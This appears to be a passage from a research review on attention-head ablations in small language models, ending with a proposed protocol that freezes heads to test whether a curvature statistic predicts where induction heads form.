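The choice of controls can change the conclusion even in a simple ablation. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared removing the strongest induction head with removing each of 24 randomly chosen heads. Removing the induction head had a larger effect in three Pythia and OPT models, but the result was weak or absent in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP in the same layer damaged in-context learning at least as much as removing the head, so an experiment without the MLP comparison could have overstated the head's importance. The number of controls also limits the strength of the evidence, because with 24 random heads the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04.

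*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) identifies a common programming error in which the code zeroes part of an attention module's output after the output weights have combined the heads. This removes a mixture of all the heads instead of one. The paper also recommends choosing heads on one set of data and testing them on another, with a continuous measure that still has room to change. Five heads passed these tests, with effects exceeding those of both random and same-layer controls, but it wasn't clear that the effects were specific to the task.

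The timing of an ablation matters as well. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) removed each of 16 heads in a small transformer before, during and after a transition. Before the transition, no removal raised the loss by more than 0.02 nats. Midway through, removing one first-layer head raised the loss by 1.41 nats, and removing any one of the other three first-layer heads raised it by 1.0 to 1.3. Afterwards, removing any one of these four heads raised it by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. The researchers think the head with the largest effect midway was the first to specialize, which is plausible, but its lead over the other three was small. Ablation before the transition did not indicate which head this would be, so a curvature statistic that did indicate it would add new information.

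### A protocol for a curvature-based location

The two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, whose 16 heads start to form the induction circuit at about step 6,500, is a good candidate for a full test. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Use one pilot run to choose the statistic, the text for measuring it and the rule for picking a head in each layer. Write all three down.
2. Train a new model from another random seed. At step 5,000, save the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the training data.
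3. Apply the rule and record the predicted heads before looking at any attention patterns.
4. Restart from step 5,000 once for each head, freezing all of that head's weights, and once without freezing anything. Use the same data in the same order each time.
5. In every run, record when the loss on repeated random tokens has fallen halfway from its plateau to its final level in the unfrozen run. Also record which heads become previous-token and induction heads.
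6. Repeat everything with several more seeds.

The other seven heads in the layer serve as matched controls for the predicted head. Freezing a head leaves its existing contribution in place, so it gives a fairer comparison than removing the head. If the prediction is right, freezing the predicted head should delay the transition more than freezing any other head in its layer. By chance, this would happen in one run in eight, and in all three of three runs with a probability of 1 in 512.

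Freezing each of 16 heads in a separate run, with one more run where nothing is frozen, requires training 17 copies of the model from step 5,000 to step 20,000. This takes 255,000 steps per seed, about as many as five complete training runs.

If the statistic doesn't change until the transition has started, the researcher can use its values from the complete unfrozen run to pick the heads, then return to step 5,000 and freeze them. This still tests whether the statistic can be used to locate the transition, but not whether it can be used to predict it. The restarts have to be reproducible, so a second unfrozen copy should form its induction heads in the same places.

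Two of the four published runs of this model developed two induction heads, so freezing one of them may cause only a small delay. Even if another head takes over, the statistic may have correctly identified the head that would normally have learned induction. Freezing the two highest-ranked heads together, and comparing the delay with that from freezing other pairs in the same layer, would show whether the two share the job. The researcher could also freeze every second-layer head except the predicted one. The transition should then come sooner than when a different head is the only one free to learn.

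If the delay is about the same whichever head is frozen, the network may be short of capacity, and the experiment doesn't support the predicted location. If freezing an unpredicted head causes by far the longest delay, the statistic did not identify the head that mattered most.

The same runs can test other predictors without more training. A researcher could rank the heads at step 5,000 by gradient norm, by weight norm times gradient norm and by prefix matching, and compare each ranking with the measured delays. Curvature would be worth its extra computation only if it predicted those delays better than the simpler measures.
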